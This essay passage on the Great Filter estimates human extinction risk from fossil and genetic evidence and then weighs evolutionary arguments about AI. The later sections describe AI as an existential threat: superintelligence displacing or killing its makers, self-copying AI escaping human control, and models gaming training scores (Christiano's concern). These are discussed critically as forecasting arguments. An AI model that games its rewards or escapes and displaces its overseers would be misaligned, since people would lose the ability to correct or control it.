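The last row seems to contradict Hanson, who thinks that signals from other civilizations would be bad news. But the implication depends on which civilizations we find. If we found many at our own stage, that would show that the steps up to that stage are easy, which makes the future look worse. Finding many that had lasted far beyond our stage would show that a civilization can survive its own technology, even if something still keeps it from spreading between stars.

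The third row is hard to interpret because, as Wilman and colleagues note, Earth's present technology would be difficult to detect from other stars. A galaxy full of civilizations like ours could therefore look the same as one full of forests. The row would also leave open whether the missing step was complex cognition, language or survival, and only survival is still ahead of us.

Failing to find life would be much weaker evidence about the Great Filter than finding it. If the galaxy has a billion suitable planets and searches show that at most 5 percent have life, up to 50 million could still have it, which is far too many to conclude that the origin of life is the filter.

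## Estimating how long a technological species lasts

If the Great Filter is still ahead of us, technological species rarely last long. We cannot check this directly, because we know of only one such species and it is still alive. The usual substitute is a reference-class forecast, which measures how often something happened in a set of past cases (the reference class) and uses that frequency as the estimate for a new case. Insurers do this when they base a 20-year-old driver's premium on the accident rate of other 20-year-olds.

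The difficulty is that every case belongs to many classes. A driver who owns a sports car and lives in a quiet village belongs to two groups with different accident rates. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. Humans are mammals, members of the genus *Homo*, large-brained animals and a technological species. Many mammal species have died out, but we know of no technological species that has.

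### Typical mammals

Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. A rate of one means that about one species in a million dies out each year, and that an average species lasts a million years. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) report in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* that earlier researchers used this rate as a benchmark for all kinds of species, but they argue that the true rate is substantially lower. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) collected several estimates for mammals.

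| Source of the estimate | Extinctions per million species-years | Average species duration (million years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal fossils, high estimate | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Fossils of mammals since the dinosaurs | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Family trees of living primates | 0.22–0.36 | 2.8–4.6 |
| Family trees of living mammals | 0.023 | 43 |

The family-tree figures are the least reliable, because a tree of living species omits extinct branches. The fossil figures suggest that a mammal species lasts between half a million and 2.5 million years.

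Fossils suggest that a species' risk of extinction stays roughly constant as it ages. If so, a 300,000-year-old species in a class whose species last a million years on average can expect to last another million years, rather than 700,000. Its chance of dying out in the next 1,000 years is about 0.1 percent.

Large-brained mammals would be a closer match for humans, but they seem to have survived better than other mammals in the past and are in more danger now, so it is unclear whether to adjust the forecast up or down.

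### Species of *Homo*

The known fossils of a hominin species usually cover only part of the time it existed. *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (van Holstein and Foley, 2024) combined 385 fossil finds from three databases and used a statistical model to estimate how long each species probably existed before its first known fossil and after its last.

| Species | Known fossils (million years ago) | Duration from fossils (million years) | Modelled duration (million years) |
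|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | 1.81–0.03 | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.35–1.65 | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.70–0.10 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 0.06–0.02 | 0.04 | 1.10 |
| Neanderthals | 0.13–0.04 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | not included | – | 0.75 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 0.20–present | 0.20 so far | 0.33 so far |

The extinct species lasted 0.64 million years on average by the fossil dates and 1.22 million by the modelled dates. On the modelled dates, *Homo* had six extinctions in about 7.7 million species-years, or 0.8 per million species-years, which is close to the mammal benchmark.

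The modelled dates put the end of the Neanderthals about 10,000 years ago, 30,000 years after the last fossils in the table. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* found that the Neanderthal population fell rapidly after about 45,000 years ago and was smallest around 42,000 years ago, which agrees with the fossils. The list also leaves out *Homo naledi*, a small-brained species that lived in South Africa about 300,000 years ago. With so few species, adding one or two could change the average noticeably.

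### What ended the other species

Researchers have mostly blamed climate change for hominin extinctions. Van Holstein and Foley tested for competition by checking whether the rates at which hominin species formed and died out changed when more of them were alive. In many groups of vertebrates, new species form more slowly as the number of species grows, and theory predicts that extinctions become more frequent. Hominins as a whole probably showed the slowdown in new species.

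*Homo* showed the opposite of the expected pattern. New species probably formed faster when more hominin species were alive, and extinctions were more frequent when fewer were alive. Van Holstein and Foley know of no other group with this extinction pattern. They suggest that a single innovative species sometimes replaced several others at about the same time. *Homo erectus* may have replaced earlier forms this way, and *Homo sapiens* later ones. Among the older hominins, *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*, extinction was not clearly linked to the number of species, which fits a larger role for climate.

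The finding about extinction in *Homo* may come largely from a single wave of extinctions. The modelled dates put the disappearance of four of the six extinct species in the last 100,000 years, when few hominins were left. The model did not include climate, so its results don't rule out that a change in climate killed several species at once. The finding was also much weaker when van Holstein and Foley used the published fossil dates.

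If our own species drove those four to extinction, they died from a hazard we do not face, because no rival hominin is left. Counting only the other two extinctions would cut the rate from 0.8 to about 0.26 per million species-years and raise the expected duration of a species from 1.3 to nearly 4 million years.

Some of these species did not disappear completely. Many people today have about 2 percent Neanderthal ancestry, according to the anthropologist John Hawks, and people in Papua New Guinea have roughly 3 percent from the Denisovans, another extinct group. Our species may also be the product of a merger. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, estimate that two populations split about 1.5 million years ago and rejoined about 300,000 years ago, and that one contributed about 80 percent of our ancestry and the other 20 percent.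 Neither exists as a separate population today, but both have billions of descendants. Merging in this way is not the kind of ending that people worried about human extinction fear, so the fossil durations of *Homo* species probably overstate the risk.

### Did our ancestors nearly die out?

A species that survives may still have come close to extinction. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. At 24 years per generation, they would have remained close to extinction for about 4,900 generations.

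Their method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on. Past changes in population size affect these counts, so a computer can search for the population history that best explains them. But very different histories can produce almost the same counts.

Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, think the crash is an artefact of this weakness. Hu and colleagues found it only in African populations, but these share ancestors with other populations from less than 100,000 years ago, so any earlier crash should show up in both. Deng and colleagues also calculated the tally that a population history with only a mild decline would produce. FitCoal inferred a severe crash from this tally, while two other methods, applied to genomes simulated from the same history, recovered roughly the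 right history. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a history with the crash fits the real data worse than one without it.

The original team has defended its result in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared FitCoal with mushi, the program the critics used to construct their alternative history. The team ran ten billion simulations to get a benchmark tally. FitCoal matched it in 194 of 215 categories, and mushi's errors were about a hundred times as large, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). FitCoal also found a population crash in simulated data that contained one. The team now reports no significant difference between African and non-African populations.

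This answers the objection about African populations, but not the main one. The critics had shown that FitCoal can find a crash where there was none, and testing it on data that do contain a crash cannot address that. Mushi's errors would matter only if they had affected the tally the critics gave FitCoal. I think the crash is more likely to be an artefact than real, though the dispute is not over.

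The fossil evidence for a population crash is inconclusive. Few African fossils date from this period, which fits a crash, but in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer says he would expect a gap in the record everywhere if the climate had been so harmful worldwide. Even if the crash was real, it would have threatened only our own ancestors. *Homo erectus* was also alive at the time, and other hominins might have survived if our line had ended.

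### A limit from our own survival

We can also estimate the risk from how long humans have survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant chance μ of extinction per year from natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of. The probability of surviving t years is then

e^(−μt)

They took 200,000 years as a cautious estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, the chance of surviving that long would be 10 percent. If it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be one in a million. They conclude that the annual risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If they instead use the 2 million years that the whole genus has existed, the limit based on a 10 percent chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

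These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. The figure for the genus also depends on the choice of reference class, because *Homo* has survived for 2 million years but most of its species have not.

Our ancestors had to survive for us to be here, so we might learn nothing from their survival (an observer selection effect). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this effect by modeling a step that early humans had to complete before they could study their own past, such as developing language or science. They first assumed that this step was equally likely to happen in any year.

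Suppose the step takes a million years on average, but humans usually go extinct after 1,000 years. Nearly all human species would die out before anyone could ask the question. The few that completed the step would have taken only about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would look back on a short history. We look back on at least 200,000 years, which is strong evidence against such a high risk. Even if the step is extremely slow, the 10 percent limit only rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

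The argument fails if developing science takes a fixed amount of time. If no species could do it in less than 190,000 years, every species that asks about its extinction risk will have survived at least that long, however high the risk. Only the last 10,000 of our 200,000 years would then be evidence about that risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because the speed of cultural change varies so much. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

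This shows that the timing varied, but not that science could have appeared within the first few thousand years. A compromise is to assume that it could not have appeared in the first 100,000 years. With a 200,000-year history, the 10 percent limit on annual risk would then be about 1 in 43,000, which is still low.

Evidence from other species and from geology is less exposed to this bias and is consistent with the limit. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions of all sizes have occurred about once every 30 million years. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, which is more often than the stricter limit allows for extinctions. But the largest eruption of the past 2 million years was 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

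### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a simpler method that requires only a thing's current age. If we observe the thing at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95 percent chance that the moment falls after the first 2.5 percent of that lifetime and before the last 2.5 percent.

If we are at the 2.5 percent point, the remaining time is 97.5 ÷ 2.5, or 39 times the age so far. If we are at the 97.5 percent point, it is 1/39 of the age. The 95 percent range for the remaining time is therefore

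age ÷ 39 to age × 39

For a species 300,000 years old, this rule gives between about 7,700 years and 11.7 million years more. Humans have used radio for only about 100 years, so the rule gives between 2.6 and 3,900 more years of radio use.

The two ranges are about the same creatures but do not overlap, since the longest time in the second is about half the shortest time in the first. The rule also implies that something of age A has a probability of A ÷ (A + F) of lasting at least another F years. The next table uses this formula to compare forecasts for the next 1,000 years.

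| Class | Chance of ending within 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| Mammal species, at one extinction per million species-years | 0.1% |
| Species of *Homo*, on the modelled dates | 0.08% |
| Gott's rule for a species 300,000 years old | 0.3% |
| Gott's rule for a radio-using civilization 100 years old | 91% |

People could stop using radio without dying out, so the last row is not strictly a forecast of extinction. But explaining why we see no other civilizations depends on how long a civilization stays detectable. The chance of an early end is about 300 times as high in the last row as in the row above it, only because the count starts from the first radio instead of the first human.

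Gott's rule depends on the moment of observation being random. A wedding guest who applied it to a couple married for one hour would be 97.5 percent sure that the marriage would end within 39 hours. The rule fails here because guests come precisely because the marriage is new. Similarly, people are likely to start asking how long technology lasts soon after they acquire it, so their moment of observation probably isn't random either.

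The rule also leaves out everything else we know. It gives the same answer as a Bayesian calculation whose prior assigns the same probability to a total lifetime of 1,000 to 10,000 years as to one of 1 million to 10 million. That prior may be reasonable for something completely unfamiliar, but we have fossil durations for mammal species and should use them instead.

### Do technological species die young?

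In *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, Whitmire (2017) uses similar reasoning to argue that technological species are typically short-lived. He defines a technological species as one with electronic devices and the power to affect its whole planet, which makes us about 100 years old. He assumes that we are typical of all such species alive now in the universe, meaning that our age falls in the middle 95 percent of theirs. If most were millions of years old, we would be extremely unusual. If their ages were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, that maximum could be at most 4,000 years. With a bell-shaped distribution centred on our age, he puts the typical lifetime at about 500 years or less.

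Whitmire then argues that the end of a technological species usually destroys its planet's biosphere. Land animals appeared about 360 million years ago, and he expects Earth to stay suitable for them for another 1.3 billion. He estimates that N technological species could arise one after another over that whole span, with N between 4.6 and 23. If they usually died out without doing lasting damage, most would have predecessors, and the chance of being first would be 1/N. If the first one usually destroyed the biosphere, every technological species would be first, as we are. Starting with even odds on these two possibilities, he calculates a probability of 82 to 96 percent that the biosphere is destroyed.

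The result depends heavily on the starting odds. With N at 14, a starting probability of 50 percent rises to 93 percent, but one of 1 percent rises to only about 12 percent. The calculation also assumes that new technological species would keep evolving. If they usually evolve at most once on a planet, being first is no surprise. Whitmire rejects this possibility because we would then expect to have appeared late in Earth's habitable period. Our early appearance does suggest that technological species evolve fairly easily, but not conclusively.

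The main objection to the age argument, the one about the wedding guest, is that a species that will last a billion years would also ask this question when it was young and conclude that it was about to die. Whitmire accepts this, but replies in a second paper with the same title, *Implication of our technological species being first and early* (2018), that the objection only replaces the class of all technological species with a class of young ones. We are bound to be typical of the young ones, so comparing ourselves with them teaches us nothing. He compares us to college students who hear about the principle in class. They ask at a particular age, but that age is also fairly typical for people in general.

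The analogy works only because a human life lasts about 80 years, which makes 20 an ordinary age. Whitmire admits that it would fail for infants. Whether we are more like students or infants depends on how long technological species last, which is what Whitmire set out to estimate.

Whitmire also rejects the doomsday argument, another well-known argument for an early end. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If you are a random draw from all the people who will ever live, your place in the order suggests a total of about 200 billion, because you would be very unlikely to come this early if the total were a billion billion. Allied statisticians used the same mathematics in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks. Whitmire objects that they were sampling tanks that already existed, whereas people who don't exist yet can't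 be drawn. You could not have been Cleopatra or someone in the 28th century. The objection also applies to Gott's rule, which treats our present moment as a draw from a lifetime that is mostly still to come.

Whitmire thinks the objection does not apply to his argument because he compares us only with species that exist now. But we were not drawn at random from those species either, and we could not have been another species, just as one person could not have been another. His argument also requires that at least 100 or so technological species exist. If we are alone in the observable universe, which Sandberg and colleagues considered quite possible, we are typical only because there are no others, and our age is no guide to how long such species last.

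One of his examples conflicts with his main assumption, that we are typical. To show that the average lifetime could be long even if most technological species die out early, he supposes that 99 percent last 100 years and 1 percent last a billion years. Nearly all the species alive at any moment would then be very old, because the short-lived ones disappear so quickly, and we would be extremely unusual. So if he is right that we are typical, even a small share of very long-lived species is ruled out, and his argument is bleaker than he presents it.

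### Old hazards and new ones

The fossil record supports forecasts about hazards that our ancestors also faced, such as asteroids, eruptions, changes in climate and competition with other animals. The mammal rates, the *Homo* rates and the limit from our own survival all imply that the extinction risk from these hazards is roughly 1 percent or less per 1,000 years. The risk is probably lower still for people today, because we are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed nearly everyone in every environment where people live and left the survivors unable to sustain themselves.

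The record is also of some use for old hazards that modern life makes worse, such as natural disease, which air travel could spread much further than in the past. If natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as all natural hazards combined used to be, by the most cautious limit of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, or 870 times by their least cautious one.

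No such comparison is possible for hazards without a precedent. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk in that single year would have been more than four times Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. They use one in 1,000 as an illustration, and there has been no nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals from which to estimate the real figure.

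Their method can rule out only high risks when a technology has a short history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 81 years, and humans would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving that long if the annual risk of extinction were about 2.8 percent. The method therefore does not rule out lower risks, including some that would probably end the species within a few centuries. For a technology only five years old, such as the newest kinds of AI, it rules out only risks above about 37 percent a year.

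## Evolutionary evidence in arguments about artificial intelligence

A few years of experience with modern AI can rule out only very high risks, so people forecasting AI often turn to the much longer record of evolution. They first used it to argue that engineers could build a human-level mind.

### Evolution did it, so engineers can

Long before people built aircraft, birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and in the roboticist Hans Moravec's view natural intelligence gives engineers the same assurance about intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers argued similarly that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, before long.

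Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, object that this argument assumes human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily. They describe two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Because of the observer selection effect, our existence alone does not show which is true. If human-level intelligence evolved only through such extreme luck, the fact that it evolved is no evidence that engineers will be able to build it.

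The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, then puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the people in the rooms. After heads everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1 percent are, so heads is 100 times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you were also more likely to exist after tails, because tails produces 100 times as many people. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

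The self-indication assumption favours, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, and no fossil evidence could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom expect some readers to reject such a strong conclusion drawn from almost no evidence, so they also work out what the evolutionary record implies under the self-sampling assumption alone.

The intelligence of crows, elephants and octopuses, which are all outside our own line, is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain without extraordinary luck. Hard-step calculations limit how much luck the later stages could have required. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years or so since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

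Luck may still have played a role that this evidence does not rule out. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may be harder to imitate than they look. A crow's brain may also work in a way that nobody could extend to human level, just as the programs that beat people at chess were of little use for anything else. The timing evidence cannot detect dead ends. If most planets quickly evolve a poor kind of nervous system, and the animals that have it prevent a better kind from evolving, few planets will ever produce intelligence, yet the history of those few will look normal. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that observer selection weakens the evolutionary argument without defeating it.

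### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ in total, and allowing for all other animals raises this to 10²⁵. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run these neurons a billion times faster than real time. Depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs, they put the requirement at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶.

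Engineers could avoid much of this work. Natural selection is not directed toward intelligence, and much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defences and parasites' ways of evading them. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a more direct search would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

Later forecasters, notably Ajeya Cotra, treated evolution's total computation as an upper limit on what human-level AI would require and used it to help estimate when such AI would arrive. The limit holds only if Earth was typical in producing intelligence. If only one in a million planets like ours does so, rerunning evolution until intelligence appeared would require simulating a million planets on average.

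These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because engineers instead trained artificial neural networks, largely on human writing, with far less computing power than the range Shulman and Bostrom calculated. The resulting systems write software and solve hard mathematics problems, so few people now need the example of evolution to believe that machines can reason.

This engineering success is in one way better evidence about intelligence than our own existence, because people would be here to ask the question even if engineers had failed. It counts against the idea that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only an astronomically long search could find one.

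The success of AI systems is only weak evidence about how often intelligence evolves. These systems learn from text written by people, who had already evolved intelligence, whereas evolution had no examples to learn from. Engineers also did not have to solve the problems that seem to keep most animals' brains small, such as feeding a growing brain for years before it is useful. If clever animals rarely develop open-ended culture because they lack language, a machine learning language from people is not evidence that animals could easily have invented it.

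### AI as the Great Filter

If engineers on Earth can build such machines, engineers on older planets may have done so long ago. The astronomer Michael Garrett thinks this could explain why we see no other civilizations. Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI improves much faster than space travel, so every civilization develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than its makers) while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of their weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might release a lethal virus. A civilization spread over several planets could survive a disaster on one of them and learn from it, but building self-sufficient settlements may take centuries.

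Garrett therefore estimates that civilizations send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. He puts this into the Drake equation with optimistic values for the other factors, assuming that our galaxy gains about one suitable planet every ten years and that a tenth of these produce a technological civilization. A new civilization would then appear about once a century, and one or two would exist at any time, which would explain why searches have found nothing.

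The figure of 100 to 200 years rests on the assumption that disaster comes after AI and before settlement, not on measurement. The failure of the searches gives it little support, because if civilizations lasted 10,000 years, the same calculation would give 100 of them among the galaxy's 100 billion stars, and existing radio searches could easily have missed those too. Garrett also notes that biologists prefer much lower values for the chance that life and intelligence arise. If only one suitable planet in a million produced a civilization, each could last ten million years and there would still be only about one at a time.

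### Would we see the machines?

The main objection to Garrett's idea comes from Hanson's remark that a hostile superintelligence could not be the reason we see no life around other stars, "because that should be visible". *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") develops the point. An AI that destroyed its makers and then used the resources of other stars would itself be the kind of expanding life that we don't see.

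Suppose again that one star in 1,000 has produced a civilization like ours, or 100 million in our galaxy. If expanding AIs had replaced even one in a million of these civilizations, there would have been 100 such AIs, and a single one could have filled the galaxy by now. So if civilizations like ours are common, something other than expanding AI must stop nearly all of them. If expanding AI usually replaces civilizations, then civilizations like ours must be rare, and most of the filter is behind us. Miller argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that, since at most one of the two dangers (a filter still ahead of us and expanding AI) can be real, convincing evidence for both might be better news than convincing evidence for only one.

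This reasoning does not show that AI is safe. If we are the first technological species in the galaxy, nobody has built an AI before, so the absence of any sign of other civilisations is not evidence of what our AI will do. In the essay *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the earth scientist Walton favours the explanation that we are the first.

The objection also has exceptions. The clearest is a disaster that destroys the machines along with their makers, as Garrett's nuclear war would. AI is then only the trigger, and the war would have to be fatal in nearly every civilization. A superintelligence that kills its makers on purpose is harder to reconcile with the lack of visible alien civilizations, because it would have to be capable and aggressive enough to do so and then never spread, a combination Walton calls contrived.

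Machines might also stop working once nobody is left to run them. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that populations everywhere shrink until they disappear, while machines take over more of the work but remain tools. Civilizations would then vanish without violence, leaving none for us to see. Dougan also takes the absence of visible civilizations as a sign that machines never become conscious. That follows only if there have been many civilizations and spreading requires consciousness, but bacteria have spread over the whole Earth without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious.

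Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed in 2024 that AI might have no urge to expand, because natural selection would not have shaped it. Walton replies that selection acts on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself. An AI spread over many stars could not keep its copies identical, since messages between them would take years or centuries, and the copies that spread most would become the most common. This is a good reply for any AI that has begun to spread, but it does not apply to one that stays in its own solar system. Rees and Livio's proposal would therefore require nearly every AI to stay.

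Expansion could also be too fast to give much warning. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that machines travelling at 99.9 percent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind the light from their departure. Almost everyone would see an empty sky until shortly before the machines arrived. Another commenter replied that most civilizations that see an empty sky would then live early in the universe's history, before the expansion reached them, and that we are not especially early.

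### Quiet machines

The hardest exception to test is expansion that is difficult to detect. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) thinks AI makes the lack of signs of other civilizations harder to explain, because robots can travel without food, air or company. A 10 kg probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would have about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. Ivliev thinks a backup of a civilization's knowledge would take so few resources that at least some civilizations would make one. He concludes that probably no old civilization with such machines ever arose close enough to reach us.

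This conclusion depends on the probes being absent, and we would easily overlook small, quiet ones. Ivliev admits that quiet expansion would be hard to tell from none, and that searches of the Solar System for artefacts are still underdeveloped. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, suggests looking on the Moon, where nuclear reactors built from local materials would have left unusual ratios of certain isotopes. Mined asteroids would be harder to recognize, because the traces would look natural. Until someone does such a search, the silence is much better evidence against AIs that rebuild galaxies than against AIs that send out a few small machines.

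Garrett has since offered a different explanation of the silence. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, supposes that we can detect a civilization only while its technology is within a certain range, for instance between the first detectable radio transmitters and technology a million times better. If technology improves at a steady exponential rate, then

detectable period = doubling time × log₂(upper limit ÷ lower limit)

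A millionfold improvement takes about 20 doublings. With a doubling time of 25 years, we could detect a civilization for about 500 years. Garrett thinks AI might make a doubling time of one year possible, which would leave only about 20 years to detect it. Civilizations could then be numerous and long-lived without our noticing them.

This undercuts the 2024 estimate, since the same silence now fits both short-lived and long-lived civilizations. It also explains only the absence of signals. A civilization that has stopped using radio still gives off waste heat if it builds on a large scale, and Garrett recommends searching for that heat. Surveys of other galaxies have found no clear case of it.

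### Humans as a precedent

Other people reason from what humans did to other species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals need the same land, people usually get it, and some species have died out. An AI as far ahead of us as we are of other animals might treat us the same way. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments in the debate over AI risk, found 12 speakers who argued that a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human welfare would eliminate or displace humanity. Four argued that the gap in intelligence would make AI impossible to control.

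The record supports two parts of the comparison, unequal ability and conflict over resources. Many large mammals of the Americas and Australia disappeared after people arrived, and on one set of modelled dates four species of *Homo* disappeared within the last 100,000 years. Hunters can wipe out a slow-breeding species without intending to, and an AI could similarly harm people while pursuing something else. Ellery thinks an AI able to act in the physical world could compete for physical resources, but doubts that language models will lead to such an AI, because they have no senses or bodies.

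The precedent is weaker as evidence that intelligence decides such contests. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and similar tools, so if our species did replace them, a small advantage or larger numbers must have been enough. Neanderthals also have descendants among living people. Researchers cannot fully separate the roles of hunting and climate change in the extinctions of large mammals, and elephants survived in Africa and Asia, where they had lived alongside hominins for more than a million years. This pattern means that the outcome depended on more than the difference in brains, but it is not reassuring about AI, because humans have no experience of living beside anything more capable than themselves.

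The largest difference from the case of humans and mammoths is that developers design AI systems. They can choose the systems' goals, test them before release and decide how many there should be, while mammoths had no such control over humans. Domestic animals may therefore be a closer comparison than wild ones. People have bred pigs for thousands of years for qualities that suit people, and pigs have not taken control from them.

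Breeding is a good comparison for AI development only while people control which systems get copied. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, in which systems copy themselves and the ones that spread best become common. They worry that AI could move from the first setting to the second and then evolve much as wild organisms do. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay affordable protection against serious harm.

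Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to assess whether an AI system, together with the software around it, has the ingredients of evolution: copying, inheritance, variation and selection. This would make the displacement comparison testable, because the history of wild species applies less when people control more of these ingredients.

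*Becoming human in the age of AI* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same history, arguing that the adaptability that let *Homo sapiens* settle every continent will also shape how people and AI evolve together. But adapting to AI is different from adapting to deserts and ice sheets, because AI can change its behaviour in response to ours.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses the evolutionary record to question whether building a general intelligence is worthwhile. It argues that evolution gives little reason to think general intelligence helps a species survive, which removes one common argument for creating more of it. It concedes that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction, but adds that none has yet done so and that intelligence also created nuclear weapons. The fossil evidence is less negative than the paper suggests, since larger-brained carnivores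 and ice age mammals seem to have survived better than smaller-brained ones. The argument is stronger for dangers that a species creates for itself.

### Forecasts from current systems

All these arguments take an outside view, forecasting AI from similar past cases and ignoring how AI works. As with estimates of how long our species will last, the answer depends on the choice of cases. The history of large mammals makes AI look dangerous. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses the Great Filter to reach a different conclusion. Unless we are unique, the argument goes, something stops civilizations before they grow by another five to seven orders of magnitude. The barrier could be self-destruction, but not an AI that consumes ever more resources. The argument fails if we are alone in the galaxy, which Sandberg and colleagues thought more likely than not.

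Forecasters can also reason from existing AI systems. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control from people. One of his concerns is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so models may learn to game the scoring. The breeder comparison has the same problem, because breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they want.

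The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress than many others in the field do, which would leave more time to fix the fault Christiano describes. Boudry's argument with Müller and colleagues, whose reply appeared in July 2026, is also about current systems, since it depends on how near those systems are to evolving without human control.

Forecasts like these can be badly wrong, and the people who make them disagree widely. But researchers can test the reasoning behind them, for example by changing how they train a model and seeing whether it still gets high scores without doing the task as intended. No one can rerun the arrival of people in Australia to find out how much intelligence contributed to the result.
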